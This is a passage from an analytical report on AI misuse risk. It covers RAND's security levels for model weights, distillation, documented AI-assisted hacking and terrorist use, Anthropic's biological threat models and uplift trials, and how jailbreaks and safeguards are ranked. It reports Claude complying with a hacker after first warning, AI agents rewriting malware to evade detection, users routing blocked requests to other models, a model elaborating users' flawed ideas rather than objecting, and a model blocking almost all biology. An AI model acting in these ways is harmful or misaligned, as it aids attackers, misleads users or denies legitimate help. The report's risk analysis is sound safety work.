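| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | SL3: syndicates and insiders |
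| OC4 | A hundred people with varied skills, a year | Up to $10 million | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4: most standard operations by leading cyber powers |
| OC5 | A thousand people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their few top priorities | SL5: most of those top-priority operations |

RAND is less confident about SL5, the top level. It describes SL1 to SL4 as "likely" to work, but says only that SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

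The experts scored each method for each class of attacker from 1 (at most a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%), assuming that the victim was an ordinary technology company with basic protections. The scores reflect incentives as well as ability, because they include whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead given the costs and risks. Bribery scores 1 for a lone hacker and 4 for a crime syndicate. Getting a spy hired scores 1 for the syndicate, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. A military takeover of the building scores only 2 even for OC5, presumably because the consequences would deter a state that is capable of it.

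Combining ability and willingness into one number makes the table easier to use, but a reader can't tell whether a low score means an attacker is unable or unwilling to do something. This matters because willingness can change much faster than ability, for instance at the start of a war.

RAND also warns against judging an attack by what it would cost to mount from scratch. An analyst might estimate that a way of breaking into a web browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. But a state that already has one can use it many times, and each further attack costs much less. An attack that looks too expensive for what it would gain may therefore be cheap for the attackers best able to carry it out.

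### Why weights are worth stealing

The main reason to rank theft of weights high is that running a stolen model costs far less than making one. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), so a thief with $1,000 could generate at least 200 million tokens. The developer would also be unable to monitor the thief or take the model back.

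Weights are also easier to guard than most of an AI company's other confidential information. They take up terabytes, so a company can watch for large transfers, and few employees need to read the full set. The model's design is much less information, so an engineer can memorize it and take it with them when they leave.

Anthropic's 2026 safety policy uses "roughly SL4" as a benchmark for this kind of security and calibrates it to the strongest actors outside a safety regime. The reasoning seems to be that theft by a government or company bound by the same safety rules is less worrying than theft by one that isn't. If so, the right level depends on who stays outside the regime. SL4 should stop most routine operations by a top cyber power that stays outside, but RAND does not expect it to stop a top-priority one.

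A thief who finds a model's weights well guarded may instead steal the techniques and know-how behind it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's classes to these ideas. They are valuable because, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. They are also very hard to protect, since a valuable idea can leak in a short conversation. To protect them at the top two levels, a company might have to isolate its researchers in secure facilities and restrict their travel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its ideas at level 2. A criminal gang would then gain little, because it can't afford to train a frontier model from stolen ideas, but a state with large data centres might go after the ideas.

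Rivals can also copy a model's behaviour through distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. In 2024, RAND gave this low scores, 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5, but noted that they might change quickly. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic accuses operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba of collecting more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July, through thousands of fraudulent accounts, to train Alibaba's Qwen models. Anthropic's own experiments suggest that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if the exchanges hardly mention either subject. The original model's safeguards do not carry over. For a company that mainly wants a model's abilities, distillation may be a cheaper way to get many of them than breaking into a data centre.

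### What attackers did with AI in 2025 and 2026

RAND's experts were estimating what attackers could do. AI companies and researchers have since published accounts of what some of them did.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group's operation, which the company detected in mid-September 2025. People chose the targets and reviewed the results, while AI agents did much of the work in between. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same division of work in every class of attacker it investigated.

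One Russian-speaking group's motive was espionage. Anthropic links its activity to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group tied to the Russian state. The Russian-speaking group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, with a particular interest in military drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and spent several days reverse-engineering the software of a drone's vision system. It used AI at every stage. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. Attackers used to have to spend time and money getting around a new detection rule. Anthropic argues that this burden now falls on the defenders, who have to keep writing new rules.

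Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it, were after profit. One of them broke into a software company, took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and copied login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A studio in China ran a network of more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who thought they were talking to humans. The studio resembled the invented fraud gang from the start of this report, including in how its bottleneck shifted. AI had made conversation cheap, so the studio spent money on hiring people for what the AI could not do, such as live video calls.

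In the spring of 2026, a lone French-speaking hacker with a political motive attacked European parties, media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacker combined the stolen records with older leaks and built a site where visitors could search by name for people linked to a political movement. For the month the campaign lasted, the hacker used stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a paid AI service, so the keys' owners were billed for the AI.

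The motive is less clear in the breaches of the Mexican government. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, investigated and found that an unknown user had Claude look for weaknesses in government networks, write code to exploit them and automate the theft of tax and voter data, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* says Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* attributes the attacks to a single hacker and says Claude Code ran about 75% of the remote commands. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government records* instead describes a small group and says the stolen data included 195 million identities and tax records. Mexico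 has only about 130 million people, so the count presumably includes duplicates, companies or the dead. Fraudsters, extortionists and foreign spies could all use such records, so an analyst who doesn't know who took them can't say which harm to expect next.

The evidence on terrorism comes from interviews by the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich, who in July 2026 published *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, a study of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram and its rival offshoot, Islamic State West Africa Province. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she held 57 interviews with 27 former members. They described using AI for help with weapons, planning, secrecy and reviews of past missions. Juelich told AFP, in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, that the groups had set up dedicated AI units and organised training in the use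 of chatbots. One former fighter said that AI gives accuracy, whereas "trial and error can kill you", according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

This is good evidence that a violent group wanted AI and organised itself to use it, but weaker evidence of uplift, since former members' recollections can't show how many attacks would have failed without a chatbot. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of the interviews to 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner puts them in 2025 and 2026. Either way, the former members were describing older models than those of late 2026. Newer safeguards have not stopped AI models from giving such help. *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot test by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism in which almost a third of models' answers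 to requests for help with preparing terrorism gave meaningful uplift.

These cases cast some doubt on RAND's way of sorting attackers, because an analyst who classes groups by size would now rank some small ones too low. Anthropic says that intent has replaced sophistication as the main difference between state-sponsored hackers and criminals. In an earlier analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic similarly found that how well users orchestrated AI, rather than their technical skill, separated high-risk users from low-risk ones. One espionage group included two undergraduates in the Chinese province of Hunan, and one of its automated workflows found more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in a month. RAND's experts had given a lone professional a score of only 2 for finding and exploiting a zero-day, compared with 4 for a crime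 syndicate.

But Anthropic's claim is probably too strong. It says that none of the cyber operations depended on a wholly new technique. The methods that set OC4 and OC5 apart in RAND's table, such as placing an employee inside a company, still take people, patience and often the backing of a state. Anthropic also chose these cases as the most notable it had found, and its report can't cover attackers it didn't detect.

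### How many people want mass casualties

None of these cases was an attempt to kill thousands of people at once, as the most severe threat models assume. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* offers one explanation, from David Manheim, founder of a non-profit that works on long-term risks. He thinks the first question about terrorism should be why there is so little of it, and his answer is that most people don't want to do it. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, or about 250,000 over 25 years at that rate. Yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people.

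The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo was a rare example of a group with both the motive for a mass-casualty attack and enough chemical skill to make a nerve agent. In 1995 its members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and severely injuring 50. The cult had also tried to make biological weapons and failed. According to Transformer, the sarin could have killed hundreds or even thousands if the cult had spread it as a fine spray, as it first planned. Instead, members punctured plastic bags with umbrella tips and let the liquid leak onto the floor. The case partly supports the rarity argument, because even a determined group did far less harm than it intended. But the harm was limited largely because the cult planned the release poorly, and AI models are already good at planning in other fields. Most evaluations of biological risk focus more on laboratory work than on planning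 a release.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replies to the rarity argument in an essay that Transformer quotes. He argues that people with the motive have seldom had the skill, and that AI may give it to them. As an invented example of how much this could matter, suppose that 1,000 people in the world want to kill on a huge scale, and that one person in 10,000 has the skill. If skill and motive are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.1. If AI raises the share of people with the skill to one in 100, and the number with the motive stays the same, the expected number with both rises to 10.

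The main weakness of the rarity argument is that the record of misuse shows only how seldom people have had both motive and skill. We can't infer from it how many people have the motive alone, because most of them never had the means to try.

The reply also has a weakness, because it assumes that people with the motive would choose biology once it got easier, and many of them have simpler options. Boko Haram's members were already killing people and could ask AI about anything, but their reported questions were about bombs, drones and tactics. AI also can't easily give attackers the patience for a long project that has a good chance of failing. The rarity of past attacks seems a good reason to expect few attempts at a biological catastrophe, but not to rule them out, and a single success could outweigh everything else in an estimate of expected harm.

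Counting the people who want to kill is also a poor way to judge the threat from states. The Soviet biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Only the people in charge needed to know its purpose. Anthropic's September report describes five cases of researchers, several with state backing, who used Claude for biology that could support weapons as well as medicine. Anthropic doesn't assert that any of them meant harm, and its investigators would have struggled to tell from the chats, since the researchers themselves may not have known what the work was for.

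### When one system is guarded and another is not

Most of those five cases involved people getting around restrictions, and in two of them people turned to other models when safeguards blocked their requests. In one, a platform gave dozens of life scientists in unsupported countries access to Claude. When Claude's safeguards blocked sensitive requests, the platform's developers sent those requests to a competitor's model and added a check that failed if one reached Claude by mistake. In the other, a researcher planning experiments on bird flu ended up using two of Anthropic's weakest models because the safeguards on the stronger ones blocked the work. Anthropic judged that the help the researcher got was mostly clerical.

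Safeguards that push attackers to a weaker model reduce what they can do, whereas safeguards that push them to an equally good one only delay them by a few hours of programming. The benefit of guarding a model therefore depends on how much better it is than the best unguarded alternative.

That alternative is increasingly an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. In a 2026 study, a RAND team led by the molecular biologist Steph Guerra tested several of these models for biological risk. Guerra told RAND in an interview that the models' abilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can't monitor that person, close their account or repair the safeguards.

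Some open-weight models have few safeguards for an attacker to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky tasks it was given, while Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. Developers also seldom check for these dangers in the way open release would require. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models and found only one whose evaluations met all four of the standards it checked.

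Comparable ability does not make a catastrophe easy. Guerra stresses that getting information from a model is one small step, and that an attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test the agent, and release it. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quotes Guerra's view that AI in biology has not yet crossed the "most dangerous thresholds". RAND therefore recommends defences that work whichever model the attacker uses, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and detecting outbreaks early. Guerra thinks model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not by themselves slow a sophisticated state, though the prospect of being quickly detected and blamed might deter it.

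Open-weight models also reduce the incentive to steal. Few thieves would spend $10 million on an operation against an AI company if they could download something nearly as good for free. Theft is worthwhile when the secret model is well ahead of the public ones, so a company's need for SL4 or SL5 grows with its lead.

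## Anthropic's threat model for biological weapons

A model makes attackers more dangerous only if it gets them past a step at which they would otherwise fail, whether they steal, download or rent it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) explains why the company thinks a model is more likely to do this for biological weapons than for chemical, radiological or nuclear ones, and gives relevant test results.

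### Four criteria for ranking threats

Anthropic first considers expected damage, looking for threats that combine great potential harm with a high likelihood. It judges this sometimes with rough numerical estimates and sometimes informally. It also looks for threats where AI clearly adds risk beyond what other technologies and background conditions already create. It gives lower priority to attacks that have historically been rare or done little damage, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern. Finally, it gives higher priority to a threat if work on it would also prepare the company for other threats, or if the threat would give so little warning that nobody could learn from early cases.

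Anthropic weighs its criteria together, whereas OpenAI requires a danger to pass all five of its tests. Anthropic's criteria also don't include whether evaluators can measure the danger, so the company can prioritize a threat it can't yet test for properly, as it does with novel weapons. But outsiders can't easily check the ranking, because Anthropic doesn't say how much weight it gives each criterion.

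### Why biological weapons come first

Anthropic ranks biological weapons above chemical ones because their expected damage is higher. A pathogen can spread far beyond the place where someone releases it. Anthropic uses COVID-19 as a guide to the possible scale, citing estimates of 7 to 13 million excess deaths and $28 trillion in lost output between 2020 and 2025. If an attack would kill 10 million people, raising its annual probability by one in 10,000 adds 1,000 expected deaths a year. Anthropic thinks attackers with chemical weapons would probably have to carry out many smaller attacks to do catastrophic damage, which would give the authorities a chance to catch them first.

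The requirement for a clear AI role is a reason to focus less on radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic used to treat chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together but now focuses on the first two, because it thinks knowledge can speed up their development much more. The main obstacle to making a nuclear weapon is getting the materials, which a chatbot can't supply. Anthropic still works with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks.

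Anthropic ranks biological weapons at the top even though it describes past chemical and biological attacks by terrorists as rare, with limited casualties. It does so because AI could weaken the bottlenecks in knowledge and skill that have helped to keep such attacks rare. The ranking therefore depends on whether many would-be attackers fail because they lack information an AI model can give them. If they mostly fail because they lack hands-on experience or a working laboratory, biological weapons have more in common with nuclear ones than Anthropic's ranking implies.

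### Novices with known agents, and teams with novel ones

Anthropic has two threat models for these weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. The July 2026 version of its safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, contains the current wording of both.

| | CB-1: known weapons | CB-2: novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top programmes |
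| Severity | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse |
| AI's contribution | Significant help with making or obtaining the weapon and using it | A substitute for one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Anthropic's risk rating, February 2026 | Very low but not negligible | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

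Known and novel agents involve different actors because they require different work. Scientists have already published a good deal about known agents, so a model can help a novice by finding, combining and explaining that material. Anthropic expects such a project to take months and the novice to need dozens of answers along the way, and this assumption also shapes what its safeguards try to block. Developing a novel agent takes original research, which few groups could attempt. Anthropic considers an attack with a novel agent highly unlikely, because a team would have to start the project in breach of international agreements, succeed, and then release the result. It keeps the threat on its list because a weapon designed to be worse than any natural pandemic could do more damage than almost anything else it considers.

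Some teams probably fit the description. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) cites a US intelligence assessment that several states likely maintain active offensive programmes. The researchers in the five biological cases in Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report were also closer to this actor than to the novice.

The two threat models need different tests. For known weapons, evaluators want to know whether novices get further with the model than without it. The same trial would reveal little about novel weapons, because novices would probably fail at the research either way. For novel weapons, the useful comparison is between the model and a leading specialist. A model that knows all the published literature could help a novice greatly but offer nothing to a team that already knows that literature.

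In the table, Anthropic gave novel weapons the higher risk rating even though it considers them much harder to make. This seems to be because its strongest safeguards in February covered known weapons but not all the uses that could lead to novel ones. Its low rating for novel weapons depended on the model's limited abilities, which are hard to measure. By August Anthropic rated both risks as low, according to a summary on the trading site Webull, which was an increase from February for known weapons.

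### How the threshold for novel weapons changed

As of February, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covered models that could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. In April, when the company published test results for a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, it conceded that on a very literal reading Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help, because they made almost anyone more productive. It said it had meant much greater help, comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and would probably revise the wording.

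In May, Anthropic revised the threshold to cover models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce specialists, with the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. In June, it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, did not cross the new threshold. However, the company called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. Given that view, it would have been hard for Anthropic to deny that the model met the February wording.

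The new threshold is better in some ways. It specifies a bottleneck, and its severity requirement is lower, since a weapon as bad as COVID-19 now counts. But Anthropic's models were starting to cross the old threshold when the company replaced it, and they did not cross the new one. The new threshold also has a gap, because a model that halves the time needed by a team that already employs a specialist may be very dangerous without substituting for anyone. In April Anthropic acknowledged that it was unsure how much a model might speed up such experts.

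### Trials of planning

Anthropic's most famous test for known weapons is a planning trial from around the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet but none of Anthropic's models, while the others could use both the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. Staff at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

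The control group scored 25% on average. People with Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much, and people with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, or 1.70 times as much. Anthropic had decided that a model would need its stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, if people using it scored at least 2.8 times as much as the control group, which in this trial meant 70%. Opus 4 fell 7 points short, but Anthropic gives its score an uncertainty of 13 points either way, so the trial could not show which side of the threshold the model was on. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards anyway and later described the decision as precautionary.

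Another weakness of a ratio threshold is that no model can reach it once the control group scores above 36%, because even perfect plans would score less than 2.8 times as high. Control scores may well rise as public information improves, which would make the threshold harder to reach even if models were no safer.

The scores are also easy to misread as chances of success. All of the participants' plans, even the high-scoring ones, contained critical failures. A plan with 63% of the marks and one fatal mistake would not work as written, though an attacker who noticed the mistake could ask the model for help and try again.

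Anthropic did not repeat this trial with its stronger models. It was already giving them ASL-3 safeguards, so it reserved the expensive trials for weaker models whose need for those safeguards was in doubt. But it did run a harder trial, and reported results for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would guarantee failure. Anthropic would have considered it notable if the protocols averaged fewer than 1.8 such mistakes.

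Twelve biologists with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for ten biologists with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Mythos Preview also did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures. The model on its own, as an agent with extra tools, averaged 4.0 over five runs. If that small sample is representative, the PhD biologists added little to what the model could already do.

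The groups were small, so a difference of a point or so between them is weak evidence about the models. In an earlier trial, ten people with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the group with its successor, Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group could spread the work over four days instead of three, which may have helped.

### Scores on virology tests

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that automatically graded question sets make up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. One common set is the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a pandemic preparedness non-profit. Its questions cover specialised virology and include images. With SecureBio and others, Anthropic also uses two long-form tasks in which a model works through the design of a complex process for acquiring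 a pathogen.

| Test | Level Anthropic treats as notable | A model with only basic safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form task 1 | 0.80 | 0.76 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Long-form task 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 (Claude Sonnet 4) | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.397 (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | 0.483 | 0.574 |

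The Virology Capabilities Test can't serve as a threshold, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 easily beat the human experts on it and Anthropic still considered basic safeguards enough for that model. The company now reports these scores to track the trend. On the first long-form task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.89, although it is older and generally weaker than Opus 4.6. The difference between 0.79 and 0.81 is therefore probably too small to mean much, even though the notable level lies between them.

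These scores are for models working alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (February 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI, tested people using models. Novices answered biology questions on a computer, some with AI models and others with only the internet. After adjustment, AI access raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose a little less than fourfold.

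On the Virology Capabilities Test, people who knew little biology scored 27.7% with an AI chatbot and 5.1% without one. Those with a chatbot did better than expert virologists, who average 22.1%.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less dramatic result from a trial in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly divided 153 novices into two groups. Both could search the internet, but only one could also use AI models. The research organisation Active Site ran the study, and its funders included the Frontier Model Forum. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the people assessing the samples did not know which group each came from.

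The trial ran from late June to late August 2025. No participant had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants worked alone through five tasks, with no instruction beyond safety training and four hours on how to use AI. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus as a stand-in for a dangerous one. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without safety classifiers. The group also got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out in August.

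Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had the internet but no AI (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to estimate AI's effect precisely. The results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had expected about 19% of people without AI and 40% of those with it to succeed. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

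There were smaller signs that AI helped. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps, more people in the AI group had got that far. A later analysis, not planned in advance, combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

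If gains of that size multiplied across steps, five steps at 1.4 each would make success more than five times as likely. There was no sign of this in the trial, since the same analysis put the gain for completing the three core tasks together at only about 1.3, though that estimate is as uncertain as the others.

### Why planning scores and laboratory results diverge

Most explanations begin with tacit knowledge, the practical ability to turn theory into results, which people usually learn from a teacher or by repetition. A written answer can describe what healthy cells look like, but a beginner at a microscope still has to recognise them. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests they often needed to see a procedure done.

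Mistakes are also harder to catch when they sound right. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, and that an expert can judge the answer and ask a good follow-up question, while a novice may not do either. In the DNA task, models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. People with AI submitted their first orders sooner, but they were no more likely to order the right things. Several of Anthropic's expert testers found Mythos Preview most useful in the fields they knew least, and one suspected that this was partly because they failed to notice its errors.

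All the tests also use proxy tasks. Planning trials leave out the physical work, and the laboratory trial left out the planning. Its organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory, split the project into separate tasks and simplified some of them, so participants did not have to find materials or connect the stages into one project. Participants also had no reason to hide what they were doing.

People who are less worried can conclude from the trial that the need for practical skill still protects the public, and that high benchmark scores make models look more dangerous than they are. Hong and colleagues partly agree. They write that benchmarks may overestimate how useful models are to untrained people, and that the average uplift on a single task was probably modest in mid-2025.

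But they also warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate. Participants had at most 156 hours in the laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions, and could not study at home. That is about four working weeks, while a determined attacker could spend a year on the project. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But those who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so heavier use alone might not have changed the result.

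The pattern of failures is also less reassuring than the headline figure. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the novices managed it with the internet alone. Novices did much worse at assembling DNA, partly because the models gave wrong answers about sequences. Better models could correct those errors without improving anyone's manual lab skills. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, Anthropic's models got considerably better at related work on a computer.

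Five novices in the control group, about one in 15, completed the core tasks with no AI, no teacher and little experience. If that is representative, laboratory technique may be a weaker barrier than many people assume, at least for someone with a proper laboratory. AI would then add less at this step, and its overall effect would depend more on whether it can help with what the trial left out, such as planning the project and getting the equipment. Transformer quotes Jasper Götting of SecureBio, who considers the operational side of a biological attack less well understood than the laboratory work.

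Anthropic hasn't taken a side on tacit knowledge. It describes experts as divided and is supporting longer studies of practical skills. Meanwhile, it treats its stronger models as if they could significantly help novices. That seems reasonable given how much harm a mistake could do, but caution has drawbacks too. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions, which must have frustrated many people who only wanted help with a cell culture or an exam.

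### Evidence on novel weapons

Novel weapons have no equivalent of the laboratory trial, because asking volunteers to invent a pathogen would be unsafe. Anthropic relied mainly on expert opinion when it tested Mythos Preview in April 2026. More than a dozen specialists worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights that only a world-leading expert could give. The median rating was 2, which meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Anthropic would have considered the model plausibly at CB-2 if at least a third of the experts had given it a 4, but none did.

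The company also asked ten PhD biologists without weapons experience to spend up to 16 hours developing a plan with the model's help. The graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and heavily reliant on the model's help. In both exercises, Mythos Preview was good at summarising research and producing many ideas, but bad at telling which of them would work. It tended to elaborate on a user's flawed idea instead of objecting to it. This weakness offers less protection against a team with a good specialist than against one that hopes to use the model in place of a specialist, because the specialist could discard the bad suggestions and the team would still benefit from the model's speed.

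The results of automated tests are less reassuring. Anthropic worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to engineer gene therapies, to test how well models could predict what RNA sequences do and design better ones. Dyno had already given the task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in this field. Mythos Preview's average score was in the top quarter of human results for both prediction and design, though below the best person's. Anthropic considers this skill necessary but far from sufficient for designing a novel biological agent.

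General-purpose models may also become more capable if they can use other tools. Transformer reports that specialised programs, such as Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, can baffle people outside the field. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects AI agents to run these programs for users within a few years and explain the results in plain language. A test of a model's knowledge would miss most of that ability.

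*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably does not reach CB-2. But the reviewers think the company relies too heavily on a few people. They estimate that some expert exercises may have involved fewer than ten specialists, and only three assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. They also suspect that the RNA test understates what the model can do, because they estimate that the human participants had two to ten times its resources.

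Their main complaint is that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological abilities, although it gave outside testers a similar version to check for other risks. An independent assessment would be more useful the less certain the company is of its own judgement. SecureBio has already reviewed one of Anthropic's recent risk reports with access to unpublished information, so such a review is evidently feasible.

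## From the biological threat model to goals for red teams

Anthropic expects that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a known biological weapon, so one leaked answer would help very little. The dangerous jailbreak is one that keeps working each time the same person has a new question. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic uses this reasoning to decide which jailbreaks deserve the most attention.

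### Which jailbreaks matter most

Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks that leave a model's answers as specific, detailed and correct as before. Many jailbreaks make the answers worse. Jailbreaks also vary in how broadly they work and how well they preserve answer quality. Anthropic gives lower priority to those that work only briefly or damage the model's abilities, because someone relying on them would struggle to get useful guidance throughout a long project.

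Small differences in a jailbreak's reliability can matter a lot. Suppose a project needs 40 good answers and fails if any is missing or wrong. If a jailbreak produces a good answer 90% of the time, the chance of getting all 40 is about 1.5%, compared with 67% if it does so 99% of the time. Real projects are more forgiving, since an attacker can ask again after a refusal and recover from some mistakes. But a novice often can't tell that an answer is wrong, so a jailbreak that gets the model to answer every question may still be of little use if it also causes the model to make more mistakes.

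A jailbreak's danger depends on its breadth and quality, while a novice's chance of having one depends on effort and availability. Anthropic thinks a novice would most likely get a jailbreak that anyone can find with an internet search. Such jailbreaks exist for most models without classifiers, so a novice could get persistent help from those models without knowing anything about AI. Finding a new jailbreak takes much more effort, and even fairly extensive red teaming has found only a few. A novice might also buy one on the black market, but the seller would need every customer to keep it secret instead of claiming Anthropic's reward for reporting it, and the purchase could draw attention.

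Anthropic has turned similar reasoning into a scale for cyberattacks, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. IT Brief New Zealand reports that a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks scores 4, and a harmless example from common tutorials scores 0. A jailbreak counts as severe only if it gives attackers something not already widely available, or greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources they need. The biological ranking in the February report has no such scores, so it is harder for outsiders to predict how Anthropic would treat a particular finding.

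The ranking depends on the assumption that novices need help for a long time. Anthropic admits it isn't sure of this, because someone might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help. Its classifiers are also designed to block brief requests, so they would still reduce the risk in that case, but Anthropic is less confident in its safeguards there.

The ranking also fits novices better than experts. A specialist stuck on one problem may need only a few good answers, which a jailbreak that works on a narrow set of questions could supply. The scientists in Anthropic's five published biological cases could be in that position. For novel weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider range of uses, and it would probably also need a different ranking of jailbreaks.

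### What each safeguard blocks

Anthropic's list of ways to get persistent help from a model gives each safeguard a fairly specific job.

| Safeguard | Route it should close | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time classifiers | Getting dangerous answers with a jailbreak, or through questions that look innocent | They cost money and block some honest biology |
| Vetting for exemptions | Posing as a trusted customer, or stealing a trusted customer's API key | Each new exemption is another account to protect |
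| Bug bounty | Using a universal jailbreak that Anthropic doesn't know about | A hacker might prefer to sell it elsewhere |
| Threat intelligence | Finding or buying a jailbreak or a leaked key online | Investigators can't get into every private forum |
| Rapid response | Using one jailbreak for weeks | Repairs can be slow |
| Security for model weights | Running a stolen copy that has no safeguards | It does not cover state-backed thieves or sophisticated insiders |

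The classifiers provide most of the protection. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls them a second line of defence behind the model's own training, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks* (2026). He says they account for close to 5% of the total cost of running some models.

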